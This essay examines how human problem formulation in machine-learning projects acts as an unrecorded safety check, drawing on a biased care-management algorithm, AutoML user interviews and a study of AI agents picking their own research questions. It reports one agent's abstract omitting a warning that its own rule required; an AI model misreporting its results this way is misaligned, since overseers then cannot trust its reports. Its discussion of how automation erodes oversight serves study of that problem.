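# Human problem formulation as an unrecognised safety check, and what could replace it when AI agents choose the problem

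## What people decide before an automated project begins

Problem formulation is the work of turning a broad aim into a specific question, with data to answer it and a measure of success. In machine learning, where software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, this work starts before any model exists. If a hospital wants to take better care of its sickest patients, somebody has to decide what the software should predict, about whom, from which records, and how to tell whether it works. People used to make nearly all of these choices, but AI systems now make some of them in ordinary data analysis, scientific research and the companies that develop AI.

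That shift may affect safety as well as speed. People who choose a problem and gather data for it may notice that the project would hurt someone or makes no sense, and then change or drop it. If they do this often enough, problem formulation has been an unintended safeguard.

### One project, from aim to running system

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill patients specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. They use software to pick the patients, and such tools cover more than 200 million people in the United States, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A team building such a tool must make at least six decisions before it trains a model. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes most of these decisions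 in a survey of roughly 300 papers on how development choices make models unfair.

The team first has to decide whether to do the project at all. In what Black and colleagues call a viability assessment, the team asks whether a model would improve on the way the hospital picks patients now, and whether the hospital has the data, money and staff to build and maintain one. Refusing to build is a natural outcome at this stage, but it gets harder once people have spent months on the work.

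The team then chooses a prediction target. No database has a column for "needs extra care", so the team must find a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place, such as next year's medical costs or the number of active chronic conditions. The form of the target can also change who is selected. In work on choosing taxpayers for audit, a model that predicted the amount of misreported tax selected quite different people from one that predicted whether the amount passed a threshold.

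The team then decides which inputs the model may use. Some inputs predict well but are still objectionable, such as access to a telephone, which courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will turn up. The team also has to decide whom the predictions cover. A care programme could score everyone with insurance or only people who saw a doctor last year, but the second choice leaves out anyone who could not get an appointment. The choice of data source raises a similar problem, because insurance claims record the treatment people received but little about the treatment they went without.

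The last decision is how to measure success. It belongs with the other five because nobody can tune a model without a measure to tune it towards, although Black and colleagues treat testing as a later stage. A team could score its model on how closely it forecasts costs or on how many of the sickest patients end up in the programme, and a model can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

One widely used commercial tool went wrong at the choice of target, which was health-care costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study in Science by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a forecast of cost understates their need. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of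 Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. People chose that target, and the choice of target is a fairly typical place for such a fault to enter. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, concludes more generally that a project's fairness stems from its formulation as often as from any property of the finished model.

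### What automated machine learning left to people

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that selects, tunes and sometimes prepares data for models, given a task and a dataset. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) sorted the systems of the time into seven levels by which steps they automated. At Level 0, programmers write everything by hand. Level 1 tools supply a ready-made learning algorithm, Level 2 tools add separate help with tuning and comparing models, and Level 3 tools do the learning and the comparison jointly. Level 4 adds feature engineering, which turns raw records into variables a model can use. Level 5 adds the labelling of examples and the construction of training and test sets. Level 6 is the only level at which the software also formulates the task and recommends results, and the paper's chart of example systems has three question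 marks in that row.

If the care project used a Level 3 tool, people would still make all six decisions before the tool received its data. The tool would take a table of patients with one column marked as the target and return the best model it could find for that column. If the column held costs, the tool would return an excellent forecast of costs.

Karmaker and colleagues knew that this earlier stage mattered, and they cite industry practitioners' view that "the right set-up is often more important than the choice of algorithm". They also describe task formulation as a slow, arduous exchange between a data scientist who doesn't know the field and a domain expert who doesn't know machine learning, and they list it among the main bottlenecks for automation to relieve. Both descriptions seem right, which is awkward because the exchange that AutoML research hoped to shorten is also where a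 doctor could tell an analyst that cost is a poor stand-in for illness.

Even at Level 6, people would still have decided whether a goal was worth pursuing. In the accompanying example, a hospital wants to use recordings of brain activity to find patients at risk of epilepsy. Doctors enter that goal, and the software proposes prediction problems and recommends some of them. In 2020, it was an open question how software could judge the quality of a proposed task.

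Language models have since automated far more of the building work, but have changed less about who formulates the problem. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) gives the standard definition of an autonomous machine-learning task, which is to find the code C that maximises the metric M(I, C, D), given an instruction I and a dataset D. The agent searches only for C, while the instruction, data and metric are supplied to it. An agent can therefore write much better code than any tool of 2020 and still leave the same decisions to people.

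Those people often give poor descriptions of what they want, and software has begun to fill the gaps. The AutoML system in *iML* (2026) infers part of the problem's structure from the dataset when the user's description is ambiguous or incomplete. This is sensible engineering, but it means the system makes choices the user never made, based on whatever the dataset happens to contain. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) identifies a related weakness in software that translates written descriptions into mathematical optimisation problems. When the description is vague, the software cannot find out what the decision-maker wants.

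Surveys of data science agents suggest that problem formulation is still neglected. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, compared 45 systems across six stages of work and found that only six covered the first stage, which includes problem formulation. One of those six recovered about 60% of the insights planted by a benchmark's designers when it was given well-specified goals, and about 40% when the goals were vague. Models have improved a lot since those tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but the division of labour between people and agents has changed more slowly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, rate systems on a scale from L0 to L5. They place many existing systems at L1, where the software only answers prompts and makes suggestions. More advanced systems reach L2, where people design the workflow and agents carry out steps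 in it. The most advanced show early forms of L3, where a person states an intention and the agent designs the workflow under supervision. L4 agents would search an organisation's data and find problems to work on without instructions, which Luo and colleagues still describe as a vision.

### Area, question and reporting

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, under which the system, not a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of research. The paper contrasts these agents with AutoML, which searches a restricted space of options using a criterion that a computer can check. A research agent may have to come up with the hypothesis and the criterion itself.

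Reports that an AI system "did the research by itself" tend to conflate three decisions: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to report. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates them. Fujimura then left the choice of question to an agent and reported every run.

In the best-known demonstrations, people still chose the research topic and decided which results to report. The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers from start to finish, works in a subfield that its user specifies. The AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses, works on research goals that scientists give it. Developers picked the most promising complete outputs from the second version of The AI Scientist and submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. Ding and colleagues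 list post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing the results, among the reasons why a machine-written paper may claim more than the work supports. Human papers have the same problem.

The middle decision can be split, with agents formulating the possible problems and a person choosing among them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents drew up a numbered list of candidate topics, and the researchers' next prompt told them to write up topic 3. How much of a check this choice provides depends on what the person knew about topic 3, and a line in a numbered list gives little information about the data or the measure of success behind it.

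For the care project, the area setting (the instruction that tells an agent where to look) might be a sentence about using hospital records to improve treatment. The agent would then choose cost or illness as the target partway through its run. The person who wrote the sentence would learn of that choice only from the results or by reading the record of the work.

### Direction, authorization and the levels of automation

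*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides decision-making at companies that use AI to develop AI into two functions. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving or rejecting consequential steps, such as a large training run or the deployment of a model. An agent can set direction without the power to authorize. For example, it might choose every question in a research programme and still need approval before it uses an expensive computing cluster.

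Pistillo and colleagues use six levels, AL0 to AL5, to describe how far AI has automated a task. The scale comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research institute Epoch AI attempts to break AI research into more than sixty tasks and rate each one.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps occasionally, with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
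| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement |

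The step from AL3 to AL4 probably matters most for problem formulation. At AL3, a person still makes the decisions. At AL4, where Anthropic places about a quarter of its AI research and development work, the person supplies a high-level request, and the agent can do much of the work of turning it into a specific question during its run.

Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective. They also apply only to single tasks, which matters because automation varies widely between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open AI model rated their own use of AI on a different scale, from L1 to L5. Running experiments and deploying models was rated L4, while designing model architectures and learning algorithms was rated L2. These are one team's ratings of its own work, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The same level number also means different things on different scales.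 A Level 4 system in the 2020 AutoML scheme builds variables from raw records, an L4 data agent would find its own problems, and an AL4 research task still begins with a person's request.

### Designed controls and implicit checks

Ethics committees, code review, and company rules that only people may authorize certain go/no-go decisions are designed controls, meaning that somebody set them up to catch problems. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it goes live. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose whether they have rules reserving go/no-go decisions for people, and which decisions those rules cover. Each of these controls has an owner, and when one lapses, someone can notice a missing signature or an absent member.

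An implicit check is a step that stops some harm although nobody designed or recorded it as a safety control. For example, an analyst building a table of cost records for the care project might notice that patients from one district, whom local doctors describe as very ill, hardly appear among the high spenders. If the analyst mentions this and the team changes its target, the team has averted a harm that no procedure required it to look for. If software builds the table in a minute instead, the hospital saves a week of work, but the analyst no longer looks at the records. Nobody has to approve the loss of this check, because nobody had recorded it as a control.

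Designed controls might make up for this, but many automated data science agents lack them. Rahman and colleagues report that over 90% of agents have no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. That figure looks too high, because their own table lists none for 24 of the 45 agents and at least something for the rest, often a validation step or a person in the loop.

The claim to test is that people prevent some harm when they frame a problem, and that automation removes this check without anyone deciding to remove it. Either part could be wrong. People may catch very little harm at this stage, in which case automating it removes little protection. Or they may catch a good deal, and companies may notice this and put something in the check's place.

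*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the ground-level understanding they need to spot errors. A reviewer may then still have the power to reject work but not know when to use it. They also list effects that could offset this loss. Automation could give researchers more time for oversight, AI systems' logs could make their work easier to audit than a person's, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. They present all of these as possibilities and propose measurements because the data to decide between them are missing.

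The care-management tool is one case against the idea that human problem formulation acts as a safety check, since people framed that problem and the faulty target still went into wide use. Cases where the check worked are harder to find, because a team that drops a bad project at the outset leaves no model to audit. Black and colleagues also found very little published work on how teams decided whether to build a model.

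## What people catch and miss when they frame a problem

The evidence that problem formulation works as a safety check is indirect, because abandoned projects leave few records. Researchers have interviewed people who frame problems for a living, one researcher spent half a year inside a corporate data science team, and Obermeyer and colleagues traced the damage from one badly chosen target in unusual detail. Spelling out how framing a problem could prevent harm makes it easier to judge what this evidence supports.

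### Four ways framing can stop harm

Scarce time is the crudest of the four. People drop projects that don't look worth months of work. If an analyst suggests predicting which patients will complain about the food, a manager with only two analysts will probably say no. This stops harmful projects more or less by accident, because the manager is judging the project's value to the hospital. Senseless projects will usually fail that test, and so will many harmless ones, but a harmful project that is profitable will pass.

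Accountability can stop harm when a named person has to answer for a choice. An analyst who picks cost as the target for the care project may later have to defend it to a doctor, a manager or a court, which is a reason to refuse or at least to ask around. This only works if the analyst expects someone to trace the harm back to them, which seems doubtful when the decision emerged from several meetings between two departments.

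Whoever framed the question can also tell when an answer is absurd. If the care model ranks a patient with diabetes and kidney failure below a fit 30-year-old recovering from an expensive knee operation, a person who set out to find sick patients will see that something is wrong. The model's test score won't reveal the error, because the test patients are labelled by cost, just like the patients the model learned from. *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, the fieldwork study by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes the same problem in policing, where developers use arrests as a proxy for crime. If biased policing produced both the training data and the test data, people need knowledge from outside the dataset to find the model's mistakes.

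Finally, people find faults in the data by handling it. A common fault is data leakage, where information about the answers reaches the system being tested and makes its results look better than they are. Suppose the care team wants to predict who will be admitted to hospital next year, and its table of past patients includes a column for discharge date. Only patients who were admitted have a discharge date, so a model with access to that column would look almost perfect in testing but be useless for new patients, whose column is still empty. An analyst who has spent a week cleaning the table will probably notice the problem.

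### What AutoML users did by hand

The best evidence that people catch absurd answers and faulty data comes from users of automated machine learning (AutoML). For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML tools at work, for about an hour each, between October 2019 and March 2020. The participants had an average of five years' machine learning experience and worked on problems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and drug response. They spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. Two labelled their own examples, partly because it gave them a feel for the data. Four mentioned turning business requirements into model objectives, and all four did this by hand.

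One participant, a data scientist at a travel technology company, said the tool detected leakage only when a column had something like a 99.99% correlation with the target. In the hospital example, if clerks had forgotten to enter the discharge date for one admitted patient in fifty, the correlation would fall below the tool's threshold and the column would go into the model. The data scientist dealt with this problem by restructuring the data before running the tool.

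A stricter threshold would be of limited help, because some columns predict the target very well for legitimate reasons. Last year's illnesses, for example, predict this year's. A tool that flagged every strong predictor would throw out the best information in the table. Telling legitimate predictors from the others requires knowing when and why the hospital fills in each column. People who work with the records tend to learn this, and software could use the same information if the hospital had written it down.

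Several participants built models by hand to check the automatic ones. A programme manager in a supply-chain business did so to make sure predictions pointed in the expected direction. A data scientist at a small healthcare company used a tool that reported 94% accuracy, got far lower accuracy when trying the model out, and eventually went back to building models by hand.

The interviews also suggest that people are less willing to answer for work they haven't done themselves, so automating the work may weaken accountability even when a person still signs off on it. A researcher working on logo detection gave one tool the top mark for transparency because it logged everything it did, but still would not put it into production. Without "hands-on experience", the researcher said, you cannot "put your signature on the models". A product manager who used AutoML to detect fraud found it almost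 impossible to explain to business colleagues how the model judged a transaction, and said of working this way, "There is a lot that you let go." Six of the 16 interviewees returned to manual development for their most important projects because they had to be able to justify the result.

Xin and colleagues also reported cases where automation helped. A biomedical researcher's tool found models that the researcher would never have tried, and they beat the conventional choices. The travel data scientist examined 50 models, compared with the two or three that colleagues had managed manually, and understood the variables better as a result. A researcher at an electronics manufacturer ran AutoML as a quick test of data quality, and went back to clean the data by hand if the tool found anomalies. Automation can expose faults as well as hide them, but nobody in this study compared how many errors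 people and software each caught.

The interviews have other limits. Xin and colleagues recruited nine of the 16 participants through personal connections, each participant discussed a single project, and the researchers accept that the group may not represent AutoML users in general. People describing their own work are likely to remember errors they caught, but they can't list the ones they missed. They also have some interest in believing that the job needs them. The study concludes that full automation is unrealistic, but this is based on the tools of 2020, and agents now do much of the data preparation those tools left to people.

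My main reservation would be about the kind of error involved, if the aim is to learn about safety.

Nearly all the faults in these accounts would have made a model less accurate, and few would have hurt anyone outside the company. An analyst who removes a leaking column protects the model's performance and sometimes patients too. But an analyst who checks only for leaks will miss a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

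### Why teams abandon projects

Passi and Barocas had a closer view, because one of them worked as a data scientist in the team they studied between June and November 2017. They did more than 50 interviews and observed how the team made decisions. The team belonged to a large American company they call DataVector. One of its subsidiaries, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager at CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

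The staff first defined a good lead as someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve a loan. The data scientists then found that they had too little data to learn from, because few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The business team suggested using credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525, because American law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers rarely financed anyone with a score below 500. By this point, the goal had changed from improving the quality of leads to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

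The matching version of the problem gave most applicants at least some chance of reaching a dealer, while the credit-score version might have excluded everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed. But matching would also have copied whatever prejudices dealers already had, and a score threshold might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was better. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. Business requirements, the available data and the cost of buying more data had far more influence on the formulation.

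CarCorp abandoned the project for practical reasons. Too many people fell in the credit-score range that straddled 500, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't help, the team decided against buying commercial data, and two months later the company halted the work for lack of progress. If the credit-score version would have harmed borrowers, that harm was avoided because time and money were short, without anyone having noticed it. The same formulation might well have gone ahead if one more dataset had worked, and automation makes trying another dataset quick and inexpensive.

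More recent interviews suggest this pattern is common. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen prediction targets. The participants weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of reuse elsewhere. They were flexible about validity but often had hard cutoffs for performance. One decided whether a project should continue using a threshold of 0.7 on a common measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Guerdan and colleagues think performance is treated more strictly because it fits in a single number. A cutoff like this stops projects whose target is hard to predict, but a model of medical cost would probably pass because cost is fairly easy to predict.

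The same interviews also include signs of good judgement. A developer of an online maths tutor accepted an imperfect measure of students' progress because the stakes were low, and said that university admissions would call for a stricter approach. The director of a team that built an essay-scoring tool had adopted the most popular accuracy measure in the field, then noticed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't show, which was that the most accurate model never awarded the top mark of six. The director explained that some students wouldn't accept this and would write 30 or more attempts at an essay.

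But people also borrow formulations without re-examining them. Another participant, who was building a model for university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grades would average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. The participant knew this was risky. When teams copy a target from one another, every later project relies on the scrutiny the target received the first time, if any.

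Academic researchers don't appear to screen their projects for harm much more deliberately. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had released systems to the public. They generally agreed that considering the unintended consequences of their work was important, but they rarely did it. They had no established method for it, and academic life rewarded fast progress and publication. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that people weigh harm when they choose a research question. It is weaker evidence against checks that don't require deliberation, since a researcher can drop a harmful project out of boredom or find a fault in the data while looking for something else.

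People can also formulate a harmful problem knowingly. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student and split it among four richer applicants, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The data may be sound and the answer sensible. The person responsible can expect praise from the finance office, and the extra revenue easily justifies the time spent, so none of the four mechanisms would stop the project.

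### How a bad target passed for a good one

The developers of the care-management algorithm seem to have had no such intention, which makes their mistake more instructive. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the risk score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Closing that gap would have more than doubled the Black share of automatically enrolled patients.

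Ordinary checks would not have found the problem. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, and the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The fault appears only when someone compares cost with illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues could see this because they had linked insurance claims to diagnoses and laboratory results. A team with only the claims could have missed it even after months of cleaning the data.

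Cost also seemed quite a reasonable target. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker patients do cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, had used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, but this knowledge had no effect on the choice of target.

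To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
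| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed modestly in how much cost and illness they captured, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A team that compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

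People also repaired the fault once they knew about it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Together with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators opened an investigation and wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. In the letter, they called the results unacceptable and unlawful, "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. All of this happened after the tool was in wide use, and it began with outsiders who had access to better data.

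### What the check might be worth

None of these studies measures how much harm framing prevents, but simple arithmetic can show which quantities matter. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an organisation's staff propose 200 projects, of which 4 would cause harm. Framing stops 75% of the harmful ones, and a later review stops 60% of those that reach it. The number that escape both checks is:

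proposals × harmful share × (1 − share stopped by framing) × (1 − share stopped by review)

With these figures, 200 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4, so on average two harmful projects get through for every 1,000 proposals.

Now suppose that agents generate 20,000 proposals with the same harmful share, and that nobody frames them. Then 20,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 160 harmful projects escape. That is 400 times the original number, because the greater volume multiplies it by 100 and the loss of the framing check multiplies it by 4. If the organisation restored framing in full, 40 harmful projects would still escape, which is 100 times the original number.

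The two factors are calculated separately but partly share a cause. Scarce time is one reason people drop proposals and one reason they make only 200. An agent that can formulate a problem in minutes removes both limits. A replacement check that found faults as well as people do, but did not limit the number of projects, would recover the factor of 4 and leave the factor of 100 in place.

The example also assumes that reviewers can read every proposal. If they had time to read only 2,000 of the 20,000, and the rest went ahead unread, they would see about 40 of the 400 harmful ones and stop 24, so 376 would go ahead.

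A less obvious assumption is that the two checks work independently, so that review catches 60% of the harmful proposals that framing misses, just as it catches 60% of harmful proposals in general. The share is probably lower for those that framing misses, because a reviewer is likely to spot the same obvious harms that a project team would have spotted. In the extreme case, review catches none of the proposals that framing misses. One of the original 4 harmful proposals then escapes when both checks are in place, compared with 1.6 when review is the only check, so framing reduces the number that escape by a factor of 1.6 rather than 4.

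| Share of framing's misses that review catches | Harmful projects escaping both checks | Harmful projects escaping review alone | Factor that framing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16 |

Without framing, 1.6 harmful projects get through in every row. The factor is low at the top of the table only because more harm was already getting through with both checks in place, so a low factor does not mean the process is safer. Framing helps most where reviewers are good at finding what project teams overlook, because each check then catches more of what the other misses.

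The care-management programme gives rare evidence of how a later human check deals with a fault in the framing. The algorithm did not make every enrolment decision. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, it prompted their doctors, who saw further information from the medical records and considered whether to enrol them. The patients who actually enrolled were 19.2% Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random from the same levels of risk would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures, and even that could easily be chance. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors may have had less freedom than these figures imply. Still, although they knew their patients and had their records, they mostly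 left the effect of a bad target in place.

That case shows that framing can also cause harm, which the arithmetic leaves out by counting only the harmful proposals that people remove. At CarCorp and in the care programme, the original aim was unobjectionable, and any harm came from the way people turned it into a prediction problem. In the example, framing removes 3 of the 4 harmful proposals. If people also choose a harmful target for 3 of the 196 sound ones, or about 1.5%, framing prevents no harm on balance. Nobody knows the true rate, but cost was the standard target across a whole industry, so 1.5% doesn't seem too high. At the same volume of proposals, an agent that never rejected anything would still do better than people if, in every 200 proposals, it chose harmful targets for at least four fewer of the sound ones.

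## What happens when an AI agent chooses the research question

Agents might choose better or worse problems than people do. The demonstrations of The AI Scientist and Google's AI co-scientist can't show which, because people still set the subfield or goal. The first version of The AI Scientist had even less to choose, because it wrote its papers by modifying code templates, which usually fix the dataset and the measure of success as well. Jr. AI Scientist, which Fujimura also describes, extends a paper that a person supplies.

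Some newer projects leave people less to decide. The swarms in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* started from a short statement of scope, sometimes as broad as a whole field, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. The agents produced results faster than the researchers could read them, and a full review would have taken months. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes running thousands of agents under institutions borrowed from science, such as grants and peer review. A person would issue calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks. Under arrangements like these, choosing the research area may be the only part of problem formulation that a person still does.

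### An experiment that left the question to the agent

Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, built a system to find out what an agent does when it can choose its own research question. Each run involved one person and four agents. The person approved the instructions, set up an access key and opened a terminal. A management agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, started the session and restarted it after usage limits, but gave no research advice. The research agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, formulated the question, did the study and wrote the paper. It could consult a critic, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, once. A reviewer, also running on Claude Opus 5.5, then reran the study from its records and wrote a report, and the research agent had two hours to respond.

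The research agent had 12 hours to produce a draft, using one laptop for its computation. Its instructions ran to about 7,300 words and named no topic, though they hinted at societal problems that open data could help with. A separate document set out six steps for finding a question:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind. The agent may still choose one of these "obvious candidates", but it can't score them above 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
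2. List at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. For each, look for people outside computer science who could not make some judgement without it, and check for public data. Write at least twelve questions in all.
3. Test each question on six points. Could the study do without the new technology? Has someone already applied it to this problem? Does the answer follow from definitions, or from how the data came about? Can public records confirm any judgements that an AI makes? Is the technology available for the run? Which decision would each possible answer change?
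4. Search for earlier work on the best five questions and briefly try out the best three. Score every question from 1 to 5 on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification.
5. Send the best five to the critic, without the scores or the ranking, and decide which of its points to accept.
6. Choose the question with the highest total on the first five scores, write down the likeliest objections to it, and run a safety check.

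This is more explicit than anything the data scientists at CarCorp had. But the research agent applies every test and awards every score itself, and nothing in the system enforces them. In one run, the agent chose a mathematical question even though it had acknowledged in its own record that someone could have studied the question before 2024, which counted against it under the third step.

### How the instructions moved the topic

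Fujimura arrived at this procedure over 13 development runs, changing the instructions each time and recording the reason. Six of the runs give a fair picture of what happened:

| Run | What the instructions said about the area | What most candidate questions concerned | What the agent chose to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A classical probability problem |
| 4 | Computer science, with problems of the "AI era" welcome | AI models, or tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Faults in the editing tools of coding agents |
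| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | AI models, or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 10 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Savings from caching in workflows |
| 11 | No field, and a hint towards societal problems | Society (14 of 15) | Measurements of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |
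| 13 | The same hint, starting from recent technologies | Society (15 of 15) | Machine translation of Japan's new weather-warning names |

When the instructions named no research area, the agent listed two questions, picked one and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. In run 10, where the instructions named computer science, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had also limited the agent's storage and computing time, and the agent seems to have taken these topics from its own limits, which is probably not what a person who asks for computer science research expects.

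The largest change came in run 11, when Fujimura removed the field and added one sentence inviting the agent to devise research on themes such as finding or helping to solve societal problems with open data. The model was the same as in the two previous runs, but 14 of 15 candidates now concerned societal problems, and none matched a candidate from either of those runs. Fujimura points out that the added sentence had given the agent a different area, so the result does not show that the agent picks worthwhile problems when it is free to choose. No run removed the field without adding a hint in its place.

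The same version of the instructions also told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits and described the intended readers differently. The model and its environment varied across the 13 runs, and Fujimura classified the candidates alone. Without controls, these observations show that small edits and large shifts in topic went together, but not how much any one edit contributed. Still, the size of the jump in run 11 makes it hard to believe that the wording was irrelevant.

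The choice of model also affected the candidates. In run 13, which used Claude Opus 5.5, 14 of the 15 candidates drew on Japanese institutions and data, though nobody had asked for this. The instructions were in Japanese throughout development, but the GPT-6.1 Sol runs with the societal hint produced no such candidates.

### What the agent chose in five reported runs

Fujimura translated the instructions into English, froze the system, and then reported five consecutive runs. Each went from an open brief to a revised paper without research advice from a person. The questions were about detecting changes in tree cover, the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together, the diversity of Swiss crops, mapping small wetlands, and matching wetlands with similar water conditions.

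The agents wrote 77 candidate questions and rejected 72, mostly for practical reasons: access to a model's files was restricted, no public record could confirm the answer, or somebody had already done the work. One agent gave up its second-best question, on whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't get the software. CarCorp's staff dropped their project for a similar reason. An agent can evidently reject its own ideas quickly (choosing a topic took between 33 and 72 minutes), but the reasons Fujimura reports concern feasibility and scientific quality.

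The runs also made similar choices, although none had access to the others. Every run listed AlphaEarth, a Google system that condenses a year of satellite images into a set of numbers for each patch of ground, and four of the five chosen studies used it. The last two studies both relied on the US National Wetlands Inventory. In every run, the first "obvious candidate" was about heat. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, since few technologies are recent, have public outputs and can be tested against public records. The research model may also have contributed, but it was the same in all five runs.

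The critic never changed which question an agent chose. Over the five runs, it made 119 points about the shortlisted questions, and the agents accepted 89 of them at least in part. The agents kept their choices partly because the rules barred them from adopting or rejecting a question based on the critic's rankings or suggested topics.

Still, the critic improved every study. In the Swiss crop study, the agent had planned to calibrate and check its estimates against the same computer-classified map, so the map's errors would have gone unnoticed. This is close to the policing problem that Passi and Barocas describe, where biased arrests supply both the training data and the test data. The critic spotted the flaw, and the agent switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer later found that the agent was using the declarations both as the truth and as the labels for its audit.

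That reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four. Its main complaints were about interpretation. In the most serious case, the agent had planned a control using scrambled data, which did as well as the real data. The agent's own rule required a warning when this happened, but the abstract presented the result without one. The agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings in whole or in part. Nobody reviewed the final versions.

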